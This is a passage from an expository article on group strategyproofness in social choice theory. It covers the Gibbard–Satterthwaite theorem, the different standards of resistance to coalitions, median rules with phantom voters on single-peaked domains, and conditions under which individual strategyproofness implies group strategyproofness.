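# Group Strategyproofness and Coalition-Proof Mechanisms in Social Choice

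## What it means for a voting rule to resist a coalition

A voting rule resists coalitions if no group of voters can jointly misreport their preferences to get a result they all like better. Economists call this property group-strategyproofness. It strengthens strategyproofness, under which no voter can gain by misreporting alone. Some strategyproof rules still let several voters all gain by lying together. Parties, unions and committee blocs routinely coordinate what their members report, so a guarantee that covers only voters acting alone may be of little use to them or their opponents.

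### Rules, reports and misreports

The model has people, numbered 1 to n, and a set of possible outcomes. Each person has a preference, which is a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst, possibly with ties. A preference profile lists one preference for each person. A *social choice function*, or *rule*, takes the profile that people report and returns one outcome. The *domain* is the set of preferences that the theorist assumes people can hold and report. If the outcomes are tax rates, for instance, the theorist might assume that nobody likes both extremes better than everything in between. Without any such assumption, every ranking is possible and the domain is *universal*.

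Person i misreports by submitting any preference in the domain other than their own. Let R be the profile of true preferences and f(R) the outcome when everyone reports honestly. If person i instead submits the false preference R′ᵢ and everyone else's report stays the same, the outcome is f(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ). Person i can manipulate the rule at R if, under their true preference, they strictly prefer f(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ) to f(R) for some false preference R′ᵢ. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can manipulate it at any profile. Because the condition covers every profile, no misreport gives a voter a better outcome than honesty, even if others lie, so voters don't need to guess what others will report.

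Plurality voting fails this condition. Suppose five voters choose among x, y and z, with ties broken alphabetically. Two voters rank x first, two rank y first, and the fifth ranks z first, y second and x last. If everyone votes honestly, x and y tie, so x wins. If the fifth voter votes for y instead, y wins, which that voter prefers to x.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975) proved that changing how votes are counted cannot remove the problem. Suppose a rule leaves nothing to chance, accepts any ranking from each voter, and can return at least three different outcomes. Then either the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed person always gets the outcome they like best among those the rule can return, or somebody gains by lying at some profile. Gibbard derived this from a broader result about game forms,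 which are games without the players' payoffs filled in. Only a trivial game form gives every player a strategy that is best against anything the others do, whatever the players want. Using a ballot that doesn't ask for a ranking therefore doesn't remove the problem either.

The condition about three outcomes is necessary because majority voting is strategyproof when there are only two. A vote for the option a voter likes less can only help that option.

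One of the two main ways researchers have tried to get around the theorem is to restrict the domain of preferences. *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2017) surveys work that responds to the theorem by studying particular settings where preferences have some known structure. For example, preferences are single-peaked when the options lie on a line and each person likes them less as they get further from that person's best point in either direction. Choosing the median of the reported best points is then strategyproof. In other settings, the outcome is a set of candidates and preferences are separable, meaning that whether a voter wants one candidate in does not depend on who else gets in.

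The other way around the theorem is to charge people for the effect their reports have, which is possible if they can put a monetary value on each outcome. The Clarke–Groves mechanisms do this by picking the outcome with the highest total reported value and setting payments that make honesty best for each person. *Manipulation through Bribes* (Schummer, 2000) cites a 1979 proof by Bengt Holmström that, on most domains where valuations can vary gradually, no other strategyproof rule always maximizes total value.

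On the universal domain with three or more outcomes and no ties, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, so also requiring resistance to coalitions excludes nothing more. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) point out in *Obvious group manipulations in voting* that every dictatorship resists every coalition, because a group that changes the outcome must include the dictator, who already has their favorite. Group resistance matters as a separate requirement once a restricted domain or payments make better rules possible, because only some of those rules resist groups.

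### Two voters and two candidates

A club with two voters is deciding whether to admit candidates a and b. Each voter names the candidates they want, and a candidate gets in if at least one voter names them. The voters rank the four possible outcomes, best first, as follows.

- Voter 1: {a}, nobody, {a, b}, {b}
- Voter 2: {b}, nobody, {a, b}, {a}

In *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives*, Barberà gives an example with two voters. Voter 1 likes a but dislikes b more strongly, and so would rather admit nobody than admit both. Voter 2 likes b but dislikes a more strongly, and so also prefers nobody to both. When they vote honestly, voter 1 names a, voter 2 names b, and both candidates are admitted, which is each voter's third choice among the four possible outcomes.

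To see that voter 1 cannot gain by lying alone, go through everything voter 2 might do.

| Voter 2 names | Outcomes voter 1 can bring about | Best of these for voter 1 | Outcome if voter 1 honestly names a |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | nobody, {a}, {b}, {a, b} | {a} | {a} |
| a | {a}, {a, b} | {a} | {a} |
| b | {b}, {a, b} | {a, b} | {a, b} |
| a and b | {a, b} | {a, b} | {a, b} |

The last two columns agree in every row, so honesty is always best for voter 1, and by symmetry for voter 2. The rule is strategyproof on the whole domain of separable preferences, not just for these rankings. Whatever the other voter does, naming a candidate either changes nothing or adds that candidate to the intake, so a voter with separable preferences does best by naming exactly the candidates they want.

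If the two voters lie by agreeing to name nobody, nobody gets in, and each voter gets their second-best outcome instead of their third-best. This works only if both take part. If voter 1 alone withholds a's name, the outcome is {b}, which voter 1 likes least. The agreement is fragile, since a voter who trusts the other to name nobody can get their first choice by naming their own candidate. Theorists disagree about whether a rule should have to withstand agreements that the members would want to break, and this doubt led to the weaker standard of coalition-proof Nash equilibrium.

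These two voters are the entire electorate, so honest voting has produced an outcome that everybody likes less than another outcome the rule could return. A rule that resists all coalitions can never do this, because all n people could form a successful coalition by submitting a profile that produces the outcome they prefer. Barberà and colleagues note this implication and add that the converse is false, since a rule can avoid such outcomes without resisting all coalitions. Their counterexample is the rule that takes the mean of people's reported best points on a line. Suppose three people want a room at 18, 20 and 25 degrees. The mean is 21, and no change suits everyone, because a warmer room is worse for the first person and a cooler one is worse for the third. But the third person can raise the mean to 24 by reporting 34.

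### Standards of resistance, from weakest to strongest

A standard can demand more than strategyproofness by allowing larger coalitions, counting more things as a gain for the coalition, or letting its members use money. The standards below run from least to most demanding, and each implies those above it.

| Standard | What must be impossible at every profile |
|---|---|
| Strategyproof | One person misreports and gains |
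| Resistant to coalitions of at most k | Up to k people misreport together and every one of them gains |
| Weakly group-strategyproof | A coalition of any size misreports together and every member gains |
| Strongly group-strategyproof | A coalition of any size misreports together, some member gains and no member loses |
| Group-strategyproof with payments | A coalition of any size misreports together and shares out money so that every member gains |

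A voting rule f fails the weak standard if some coalition C can submit a joint false report R′ such that every member strictly prefers f(R′, R₋C) to f(R), where R₋C denotes the reports of everyone outside C. It fails the strong standard if some coalition can submit a joint false report whose outcome every member likes at least as well as f(R) and at least one member strictly prefers.

The admission rule separates the first standard from resistance to pairs, and another example separates resistance to pairs from resistance to trios. Three voters each sponsor one candidate and decide whether to nominate them, and every nominee gets in. Each voter values each of the other two candidates at −2 and their own at either 3 or −2, and reports only the value of their own. When all three voters value their own candidates at 3, all three candidates get in, and each voter gets 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. If two voters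 withdraw their nominees, the third candidate still gets in and each of the two gets −2, which is worse. If all three withdraw, each gets 0, which is better. No pair can gain at any other profile either, so the rule resists pairs but not the full trio.

The same construction works for coalitions of any size. Let u be the value to a voter of their own candidate, and let v be the loss they suffer from each rival candidate. A voter who withdraws together with m − 1 others gives up u and avoids a loss of (m − 1)v, so the joint withdrawal benefits them only if (m − 1)v > u. Raising u relative to v can make the smallest successful coalition as large as we like. A proof that a rule resists coalitions of up to ten voters is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it resists coalitions of eleven.

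The weak and strong standards differ when a coalition member is indifferent between outcomes. *Group strategy-proof social choice functions with binary ranges and arbitrary domains* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2010) gives the example of a rule under which one person decides between x and y, and x is chosen whenever that person is indifferent. The rule meets the weak standard because only the decider can change the outcome, and the decider never strictly gains by misreporting. But if the decider is indifferent and a friend prefers y, the decider can claim to prefer y. This helps the friend without hurting the decider, so the rule violates the strong standard.

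The last two standards differ in whether coalition members can pay one another. Suppose three voters, none of them indifferent, choose between x and y by majority. Voter 1 values x 10 dollars more than y, and voters 2 and 3 each value y 1 dollar more than x. If everyone votes honestly, y wins. Without payments, the rule is strongly group-strategyproof because everyone who prefers x already votes for it, and anyone else who helped x win would be worse off. With payments, voter 1 can give voter 2 five dollars to vote for x, which leaves voter 1 better off by 5 dollars and voter 2 by 4 dollars. In general, a coalition whose members can pay one another can make every member better off whenever it can raise their total value, because they can divide the surplus.

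Several authors think that full group-strategyproofness is too strong a requirement. To lie jointly, the members of a large group must know one another's preferences and coordinate their reports, and Schummer argues that in many situations this is not a practical worry. Small groups are a more realistic concern, and two people who can arrange a joint lie can probably arrange a payment too. Schummer therefore calls a rule bribe-proof if it is strategyproof and no person can profitably pay one other person to misreport. Only the person who is paid misreports, and there is only one payment. Schummer keeps the condition narrow because most of the results are impossibilities, and an impossibility result is stronger when it follows from a weaker requirement.

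Serizawa (2006), in *Pairwise strategy-proofness and self-enforcing manipulation*, also looks at pairs, this time without payments. A rule is pairwise strategyproof if no pair can lie in a way that helps one partner without hurting the other. This definition considers only the smallest possible coalitions but counts gains as the strong standard does, so it does not fit neatly into the table. The decider's rule, for example, is weakly group-strategyproof but not pairwise strategyproof, because the decider can do a friend a favor. Serizawa then relaxes the requirement further by ignoring any joint lie that one partner would want to abandon. *Characterizing Pairwise Strategy-Proof Rules in Object Allocation Problems with Money* applies both versions to auctions, where collusion between bidders is often hard to challenge in court and the auction's design has to prevent it.

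Berga and Moreno (2020), in *Preference Reversal and Group Strategy-Proofness*, prove a shortcut for preferences without ties that avoids checking a rule against every coalition at every profile. A rule is group-strategyproof if, whenever it returns x at one profile and a different outcome y at another, at least one person ranks x above y in the first profile and y above x in the second. To see why, suppose a coalition moves the outcome from x to y by lying, and every member truly prefers y. By the condition, someone's report must have switched from favoring x to favoring y. That person cannot be an outsider, since outsiders' reports have not changed, or a member, since all members favored y from the start. The admission rule fails the condition because both voters already ranked an empty intake above {a, b} before they agreed to lie. The converse holds for rules with at most three possible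 outcomes, but Berga and Moreno give a counterexample with four.

### One name for several standards

Papers use "group-strategyproof" without a qualifier for different standards, so readers have to check the definition in each one. The 2017 survey by Barberà and colleagues uses it for the weak standard, as do Berga and Moreno, and Arribillaga and colleagues. Serizawa and much of the cost-sharing literature use it for the strong standard. Schummer calls the weak standard "coalitional strategy-proofness." In their 2010 paper, Barberà and colleagues use the unqualified term for an intermediate standard, in which some coalition members may end up no better or worse off but every member must change their report. They show that this standard is usually equivalent to the strong one. For a rule that only ever selects one of two alternatives from a longer list, the standards are equivalent if each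 person has at least two admissible preferences favoring each of the two.

The definitions are equivalent when no voter is indifferent between two different outcomes. Any change of outcome then makes each member of a coalition either better off or worse off, so if nobody loses, everybody gains. Papers on voting can therefore be casual about which definition they use. The choice matters more in problems of dividing goods or costs, where a person who cares only about their own share is indifferent between all divisions that leave it unchanged. In these problems, whether a theorem is true can depend on the definition.

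A proof that a rule is group-strategyproof is stronger under the strong definition, whereas a proof that no acceptable rule is group-strategyproof is stronger under the weak one.

### A coalition's power and its gain from lying

All these standards concern lying, so none of them limits how much a coalition can get by telling the truth. Arribillaga and colleagues use two terms to describe a coalition's power. A coalition can *force* an outcome if some joint report of its members guarantees that outcome whatever the outsiders do, and it can *veto* an outcome if some joint report excludes it. Neither definition depends on what the members want or whether their reports are honest.

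A voting rule can be strongly group-strategyproof and still let a coalition control the outcome. Suppose that 101 people choose between two answers by majority vote, and nobody is indifferent. Any 51 of them can force either answer. But if 51 people want the same answer, they get it by voting honestly. The other 50 already vote for the answer they want, so a coalition could change the result only with the help of someone who would lose by it. A dictatorship is the extreme case, because one person controls the outcome. A rule that returns the same outcome regardless of the reports also resists every coalition, though it gives nobody any power. Preventing a faction from dominating a vote requires a different remedy, such as a higher threshold or protected rights for minorities.

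The definitions also don't cover recruitment. They compare honest reports with false reports from the same voters, whose preferences are held fixed. A faction that signs up new members before the meeting, or persuades opponents to change their minds, changes the profile itself. If the 50 losing voters bring in two like-minded newcomers, they win by 52 to 51, and every ballot is honest. The definitions don't cover one person voting under several names either, since that is a lie about the number of voters, which the theory takes as given.

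Power does affect the gain from lying in one respect. In the admission example, either voter can force a candidate in, but keeping a candidate out takes both. When they vote honestly, each uses the individual power to admit a candidate, and they leave their joint veto unused. Lying lets them use the veto, and both gain because each cares more about keeping one candidate out than about getting the other in.

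### Origins in the 1970s

People have discussed strategic voting since antiquity. Barberà and colleagues mention the Roman writer Pliny the Younger and the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull, and note that Kenneth Arrow, whose *Social Choice and Individual Values* shaped the modern field, raised the subject without analyzing it. William Vickrey in 1960 and Robin Farquharson in 1969 developed it further. Systematic work began with the theorems of 1973 and 1975, and researchers began studying groups within a few years. In 1976, Prasanta Pattanaik published two papers on threats and counter-threats in voting, where a would-be manipulator must consider how others may respond.

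In 1979, Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin's *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* extended the Gibbard–Satterthwaite result from voting to economies in which people exchange goods. The same year, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont examined coalitions under the Clarke–Groves mechanisms. According to Schummer, they considered two public outcomes and let coalition members pay one another. They found that for any fixed coalition size smaller than the whole population, no Clarke–Groves mechanism resists coalitions of that size. Barberà's "A Note on Group Strategy-Proof Decision Schemes" also appeared in 1979. The best-known positive result followed in 1980, when Hervé Moulin described all the strategyproof rules for choosing a point on a line when preferences are single-peaked, rules that resist groups as well as individuals.

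## The median rule for choices on a single scale

Moulin's rules apply when the options lie on a single scale, such as tax rates, closing times or speed limits. Each person reports a favorite value, and the rule returns one value for everybody. Whether people can gain by lying depends on how they rank the other values, so the theory starts with an assumption about those rankings.

### Single-peaked preferences

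Let the options be points on a line. A person's preference is *single-peaked* if they have one best point p and, of any two options on the same side of p, they strictly prefer the one nearer to p. In symbols, they strictly prefer x to y whenever y < x ≤ p or p ≤ x < y. Duncan Black introduced the idea in 1948. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) illustrates it with a politician whose favorite income tax rate is 20%. It would be odd for this politician to rank 70% second and 40% third, and single-peakedness rules this out because 40 lies between 20 and 70.

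The definition does not restrict how a person ranks options on opposite sides of the best point. Someone whose best point is 30 may prefer 20 to 60, prefer 60 to 20, or like them equally. Equivalently, the ranking has no valley, meaning no option that the person likes less than some option to its left and some option to its right.

### Five voters and one number

Suppose five club members are setting an annual fee between 0 and 100 dollars, and their best points are 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80. Under the median rule, each member reports a best point and the club adopts the middle report. If everyone is honest, the fee is 30.

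The members at 60 and 80 want a higher fee. Reporting larger numbers does not raise it, because 10, 20 and 30 remain the three lowest of the five reports, so the median is still 30. They can change the fee only if at least one of them reports less than 30, which lowers it.

| What the members at 60 and 80 report | All five reports in order | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 80 (honest) | 10, 20, 30, 60, 80 | 30 |
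| 100 and 100 | 10, 20, 30, 100, 100 | 30 |
| 0 and 80 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 80 | 20 |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |

Together, these two members can produce any fee from 10 to 30, but they already get the fee they like best in that range by reporting honestly.

The mean of the best points is 40, and one member can move it. If the member at 80 reports 100, the mean rises to 44. If the member at 60 also reports 100, it rises to 52. Without the upper limit of 100, the member at 80 could report 280 and get a fee of 80. Members who want a lower fee have the same reason to exaggerate downwards. If all five exaggerate as much as the scale allows, the reports are 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100. The mean is then 40 again, but the reports show only whether each member wanted a higher or lower fee.

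Besides resisting lies, the median is a better compromise than the mean if each member's loss is the distance between the fee and their best point. These distances add up to 110 dollars at the median fee of 30 and 120 at the mean fee of 40. Procaccia and Tennenholtz, in *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money*, explain that the median always minimizes this total because any move away from it takes the outcome further from more than half of the people. The mean does better if large losses count disproportionately, because it minimizes the sum of squared distances, which is 3,400 at 40 and 3,900 at 30.

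A club that cares most about its unhappiest member would instead set the fee at 45, halfway between the lowest and highest best points, so that nobody is more than 35 dollars from their favorite. At the median, the member at 80 is 50 dollars away. But the members at either end can manipulate the halfway rule. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee the worst-off person a distance of less than twice the smallest possible. The median keeps that distance to at most twice the smallest possible, as does any rule whose outcome always lies between the lowest and highest best points.

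The median stays at 30 whether the top two members want 60 and 80 or 31 and 32. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, treat this as a virtue even when everyone is honest, by analogy with statistical estimates that outliers cannot distort, although it can look like a flaw because the rule ignores strong feelings at the ends of the scale. They consider rules that may choose several options but never choose one that everybody likes less than another. They add two requirements: changes in the most extreme best points must not affect the result, and no chosen option may lose a majority vote to a rejected one, however people rank the options away from their best points. For an odd number of voters, only the median rule satisfies all these conditions.

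### Why no coalition gains by moving the median

Let the number of voters be odd, n = 2k + 1, and let m be the median best point when everyone is honest. Then at least k + 1 voters have best points at or below m, and at least k + 1 have best points at or above it. Suppose a coalition lies, the outcome rises from m to a higher point y, and every member prefers y to m.

1. Anyone whose best point is at or below m strictly prefers m to y, because y lies further away on the same side. No such person belongs to the coalition.
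2. Everyone with a best point at or below m is therefore an outsider, whose report has not changed.
3. These outsiders number at least k + 1, which is a majority. When a majority of the reports are at or below m, the median is too, so the outcome cannot be y.

The same argument with the directions reversed shows that no coalition can profitably lower the outcome either. The median rule is therefore weakly group-strategyproof. In the club, only the members at 60 and 80 could want a fee above 30, and they cannot raise it while the other three report honestly.

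The same proof establishes the strong standard, under which some coalition members may neither gain nor lose. By step 1, anyone with a best point at or below m would be strictly worse off at y, so they would not join even a coalition that only had to leave its members unharmed. These people therefore stay outside the coalition, as before, and the outcome cannot rise.

Indifference can make the two standards differ, but it does not do so here. The member whose best point is 60 may like 50 and 75 equally, but such ties always involve points on opposite sides of a person's best point. The people whose votes must change to move the median compare two points on the same side, where ties are impossible.

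Black had already observed that the median of the members' best points beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. A fee of 30 beats any higher fee with the votes of the members at 10, 20 and 30, and it beats any lower fee with the votes of those at 30, 60 and 80. The majority that would defeat a higher fee in an open vote also stops a coalition from getting one by lying.

### Moulin's theorem and phantom voters

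The club could also adopt the lowest report, or the second highest, and still be safe from coalitions. Moulin's 1980 theorem describes every such rule. Suppose n people have single-peaked preferences over a fixed scale. A rule is strategyproof, anonymous and efficient if and only if it always picks the median of the n reported best points and n − 1 points fixed in advance. *Anonymous* means that the outcome stays the same if people swap reports. *Efficient* means that the rule never picks an option when everybody prefers another, which on a line requires the outcome to lie between the lowest and highest best points.

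The fixed points work like ballots filled in before the meeting, and economists call them *phantom voters*. A rule that picks the median of the reports and the phantoms is a *generalized median rule*. With n reports and n − 1 phantoms, there are 2n − 1 numbers, which is always odd, so there is a single middle one. Five members need four phantoms, and the choice of phantoms determines the rule.

| Phantoms | All nine numbers in order | Fee | What the rule does |
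|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 10, 20, **30**, 60, 80, 100, 100 | 30 | Takes the median report |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, **10**, 20, 30, 60, 80 | 10 | Takes the lowest report |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 10, 20, 30, 50, **50**, 50, 50, 60, 80 | 50 | Favors a default of 50 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 10, 20, 20, 30, **40**, 60, 60, 80, 80 | 40 | Approximates the mean |

Placing all four phantoms at 50 suits a club whose fee is already 50 and whose members want to change it only by consensus. If all five members want less than 50, the fee falls to the highest of their reports, and if all five want more, it rises to the lowest. Otherwise it stays at 50. De, Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*, call this a target rule and show that such rules fare better than other generalized medians when voters may be indifferent between all options.

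Evenly spaced phantoms recover much of what the mean offers. If two members want 100 and three want 0, the outcome is 40, the same as the mean. The outcome is also 40 in the club's case. But when four members want 30 and one wants 80, the mean is 40 and the rule returns 30. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) finds that evenly spaced phantoms give the best strategyproof rule for the group as a whole if losses grow with the square of distance and every best point is equally likely.

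The phantoms are evenly spaced because each is best placed at the expected mean of everyone's best points when it is the outcome. Suppose the outcome is a phantom at α, with j of the n voters above it and the rest below. On average, the voters above are at (α + 100)/2 and those below are at α/2, so the expected mean is α/2 + 50j/n. Setting this equal to α gives α = 100j/n. For five members, that puts the phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80.

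Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, separates the roles of anonymity and efficiency in the theorem. Without either condition, a strategyproof rule that depends only on people's best points has one parameter a(S) for every set S of voters, including the empty set. When the ends of the scale are available options, a(S) is the outcome if everyone in S reports the bottom of the scale and everyone else reports the top. Each S gives a value, the larger of a(S) and the highest report in S, and the outcome is the smallest of these values. With five members, there are 32 parameters. The resulting rules include dictatorships. For example, the first member is a dictator if a(S) is 0 for every set that contains that member and 100 for every other set.

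Anonymity requires a(S) to depend only on the number of people in S. This reduces the 32 parameters to six, one for each size from zero to five, and these six are the phantoms. Because they outnumber the five members, the phantoms can still fix the outcome. If all six are at 50, the fee is 50 whatever the members report, even if everyone wants 20. Efficiency rules this out by requiring one phantom at the bottom of the scale and one at the top. Removing those two doesn't change the median, which leaves the four phantoms in the theorem.

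All these rules resist coalitions too. Weymark notes that Moulin's theorems remain true with weak group-strategyproofness in place of strategyproofness, so requiring protection against groups on this domain excludes none of the strategyproof rules. The proof above extends to generalized medians once phantoms are included. Of the 2n − 1 numbers, at least n are at or below the outcome m. Each of these either belongs to a voter who would lose from an increase, and so stays out of any coalition seeking one, or is a phantom, which never moves. At least n numbers therefore stay at or below m, and the coalition cannot raise the median. The argument again covers the strong standard.

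A committee can run any of these rules without mentioning phantoms. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2019), in *On Obvious Strategy-proofness and Single-peakedness*, describe generalized medians as a series of votes that starts at the lowest option. At each option, people vote on whether to stop there or move up to the next, and the process ends once enough of them vote to stop. Under the plain median, three of the five club members can stop it at any fee. Under the lowest-report rule, one member can. With a default of 50, stopping below 50 takes all five members, but from 50 upwards one is enough. European legislatures mostly use a similar procedure, voting on the options in turn. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2014), in *Optimal Voting Rules*, show that the procedure reproduces every anonymous strategyproof rule that respects unanimous first choices if each option can have its own majority requirement.

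### What happens when the assumptions fail

**An even number of voters.** If the member at 10 leaves the club, the remaining best points are 20, 30, 60 and 80, and the two middle reports are 30 and 60. Many people would average them and set the fee at 45. The member at 60 can then raise the fee to 55 by reporting 80. Step 3 of the proof fails because the members at 20 and 30, who still oppose an increase and report honestly, are only half of the voters and can't keep the average from rising.

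The remedy is to avoid averaging the two middle reports. Procaccia and Tennenholtz take the lower one. This rule is a generalized median, so it resists coalitions. Black gave one person the power to break ties, but this treats that person differently from the others. A club that wants a compromise can place its three phantoms at 0, 50 and 100. The fee is then 50, and nobody can gain by lying, because the club fixed the compromise point before anyone voted.

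**A voter with two peaks.** Suppose the member at 20 wants the club to be either cheap or well equipped. Their favorite fee is 20, but they also like fees around 70, and they prefer 60 to 30. If they report honestly, the fee is 30. If they report 70, the reports are 10, 30, 60, 70 and 80, and the fee is 60. Step 1 fails because a person whose favorite fee is below the median now gains from an increase. One such voter is enough to break even individual strategyproofness.

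Preferences like this do occur. In *Facility location with double-peaked preferences*, Filos-Ratsikas, Li and colleagues (2017) mention surveys about the Vietnam War from 1964 to 1970, in which a considerable share of respondents ranked the middle course, keeping troops there while trying to end the war, below both full withdrawal and a stronger stand. They model people who want a school near their home but not next door, so each has two equally good locations, one on either side. They prove that no anonymous rule for this problem is strongly group-strategyproof if it also moves the school by the same distance whenever everyone's home moves by that distance. With single-peaked preferences, the median and many other rules meet all these conditions.

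Possible fees have an obvious order, but people may disagree about how to order three plans for a clubhouse. Suppose the chair lists the plans as A, B and C, and three voters rank them as follows, best first.

- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: C, A, B

On the chair's order, the best points are A, B and C, so the median is B. Voter 3 likes B least and can report A instead of C, which makes A the median. Step 1 fails again, this time for a move down the scale, because voter 3's best point is above B, yet voter 3 gains when the outcome falls from B to A. Each voter's ranking is single-peaked on some order, but no order works for all three. Only an option at one end of the order can come last in a single-peaked ranking, and each of the three options comes last for one of the voters.

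Sometimes a common order exists but the chair has chosen the wrong one. Elkind and colleagues warn that if the order is instead worked out from the ballots, voters could change it by misreporting. This is why Moulin's theorem takes the order as fixed in advance. If the order can change, step 3 can fail, because other voters' false ballots can rearrange the options so that the outsiders' unchanged ballots no longer all lie on the same side of the original outcome.

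**Choosing a range.** The proof also assumes that the outcome is a single point, which can move only up or down. In *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (Yu, 2026), a group chooses a range, such as the start and end times of an event. With an odd number of voters, taking the median start time and the median end time is strategyproof. But a coalition member may accept a worse start time in exchange for a better end time, a trade that step 1 does not allow for. Yu shows that, among strategyproof rules that depend only on people's favorite ranges, the only ones that resist manipulation by groups either fix one end in advance or respond to a single person's report.

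## When protection against individuals extends to groups

When preferences are single-peaked, every strategyproof rule is also group strategyproof. This doesn't always hold when preferences are separable. For example, admitting every candidate whom at least one voter names is strategyproof, but two voters can manipulate the rule together. Economists have therefore looked for features of a preference domain that make strategyproof rules group strategyproof as well. Most of their results concern the weak standard, under which a coalition succeeds only if every member strictly gains.

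### Coalitions whose members want the same thing

On any domain, voters who all have the same preference cannot gain by lying together under a strategyproof rule. Consider any joint lie by k such voters, and suppose they switch from the truth to the lie one at a time. Let x₀ be the outcome when all k are honest, x₁ the outcome after the first voter switches, and so on up to xₖ, when all k are lying.

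Each switch changes a single report. Under a strategyproof rule, the voter who switches would do at least as well by staying honest, whatever the others report, even if some are already lying. The first voter therefore likes x₀ at least as well as x₁, the second likes x₁ at least as well as x₂, and so on. Since all k voters rank the outcomes identically, they share this chain of comparisons, and every member likes x₀ at least as well as xₖ. No member gains from the lie, so the argument also covers the strong standard. Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2007) use the same chain as a step in a longer proof in *On the Equivalence of Coalitional and Individual Strategy-Proofness Properties*.

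Under a strategyproof rule, a coalition whose members have identical rankings cannot do better than vote honestly, even if it is a party with 10,000 members. The rule must be exactly strategyproof, because even tiny individual gains could add up as members change their votes one after another.

When coalition members have different preferences, their individual comparisons can no longer be chained together to show that the coalition cannot gain. In the two-candidate admission example, each voter loses from their own switch but gains more from the other's. Only coalitions with differing preferences can manipulate an exactly strategyproof rule.

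The chain holds as long as the coalition's members rank the outcomes that arise along the way in the same order, even if they disagree about others. If a rule has only two possible outcomes, x and y, everyone who would join a coalition to get y instead of x prefers y to x. Every strategyproof rule with two possible outcomes is therefore weakly group-strategyproof.

### Sequential inclusion

Barberà, Berga and Moreno, in *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (2010), found a condition under which coalitions of people with different preferences fail as well. Take a preference profile and two options, y and z. Think of z as the honest outcome and y as the outcome a coalition would like instead. Let S be the set of people who strictly prefer y to z. For two people i and j in S, draw an arrow from i to j if

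L(Rᵢ, z) ⊆ L̄(Rⱼ, y).

Here L(Rᵢ, z) is the set of options that i likes no better than z, and L̄(Rⱼ, y) is the set of options that j likes strictly less than y. The profile satisfies *sequential inclusion* if two things hold for every choice of y and z:

- Any two people in S have an arrow between them in at least one direction.
- The one-way arrows never form a cycle.

If every profile in a domain satisfies sequential inclusion, every strategyproof rule on that domain is weakly group-strategyproof.

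An arrow from i to j means that i can start lying without giving j a reason to back out. When i alone switches to the lie, strategyproofness implies that the new outcome is no better for i than z. The arrow then implies that j still prefers y to this new outcome. Together, the two requirements ensure that every group has at least one member with arrows to all the others. The proof reuses the one-at-a-time argument, but the order now matters.

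1. Suppose a coalition moves the outcome from z to y by lying, and every member prefers y. Choose a member with arrows to all the others and switch that member to the lie. Everyone who has not yet switched prefers y to the new outcome.
2. Apply the condition again, with the new outcome in place of z, to the members who are still honest. Choose one with arrows to the rest, and switch that member too.
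3. Continue until one honest member is left. This person still prefers y to the current outcome, and their switch completes the lie and produces y. They gain by lying alone, which is impossible under a strategyproof rule.

With three options (w, y and z) and no ties, the condition is easy to check by hand. Only three rankings put y above z.

| Ranking, best first | Options no better than z | Options worse than y |
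|---|---|---|
| w, y, z | z | z |
| y, w, z | z | w, z |
| y, z, w | z, w | z, w |

There is an arrow from one person to another if the first person's entry in the middle column is contained in the second's entry in the last column. The only missing arrow is from someone with the ranking y, z, w to someone with the ranking w, y, z. The opposite arrow exists, so everyone is connected, there is no cycle, and every profile passes.

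To see why the order matters, suppose a coalition has one member with each of these two rankings. If the person who ranks w last lies first, the outcome may become w, which is the other person's favorite, so they have no reason to continue. If the person who favors w lies first, the outcome must stay at z, because they would gain from any change. The other person could then change z to y on their own, which contradicts strategyproofness. In *Group strategy-proof social choice functions*, Barberà (2008) states the result for up to three options, with or without ties.

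Sequential inclusion can fail with only four options. In the admission example, neither voter can go first, because a switch by either one can give the other their favorite outcome. Domains of separable preferences therefore fail the condition.

### Single-peaked and single-dipped preferences

Single-peaked preferences satisfy this condition. Suppose the club's fee is 60 dollars and several members would prefer 40. For each of them, the fees no better than 60 are those at or above 60 and those at or below some cut-off. If only distance from a member's best point matters, the cut-off is 30 for a member whose best point is 45, and 0 for a member whose best point is 30. A higher cut-off gives a larger set, so the sets are nested. The member with the smallest set can go first, because every fee in it is also no better than 60, and so worse than 40, for all the others.

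Single-dipped preferences also satisfy the condition. Each person has a worst point and likes options better the further they are from it on either side, as residents might when a council chooses a site for a waste dump along a road. The sites that a resident likes no better than z form an unbroken stretch with z at one end. Residents whose stretch runs from z towards y can be placed first, followed by the rest in order of how far their stretches reach in the other direction.

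Sequential inclusion applies to each preference profile separately, so if a domain satisfies it, any subset of that domain does too. For example, preferences that depend only on distance from a person's best point are a subset of the single-peaked preferences, so the equivalence between individual and group strategyproofness still holds for them.

The equivalence extends beyond these two domains. *Unimodal* preferences generalize single-peaked ones to settings such as road networks, and Vannucci (2019), in *Unimodal Domains, Anti-Exchange Properties, and Coalitional Strategy-Proofness of Voting Rules*, proves the equivalence for them on trees and many other structures. The equivalence also holds when a council is placing something that some residents want nearby and others want far away. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) shows that every strategyproof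 rule for such a mixed population is also group strategyproof and works in two steps. The reported best points of the single-peaked residents narrow the choice to at most two sites, and the reported worst points of the single-dipped residents then determine which one is chosen.

### Rich domains

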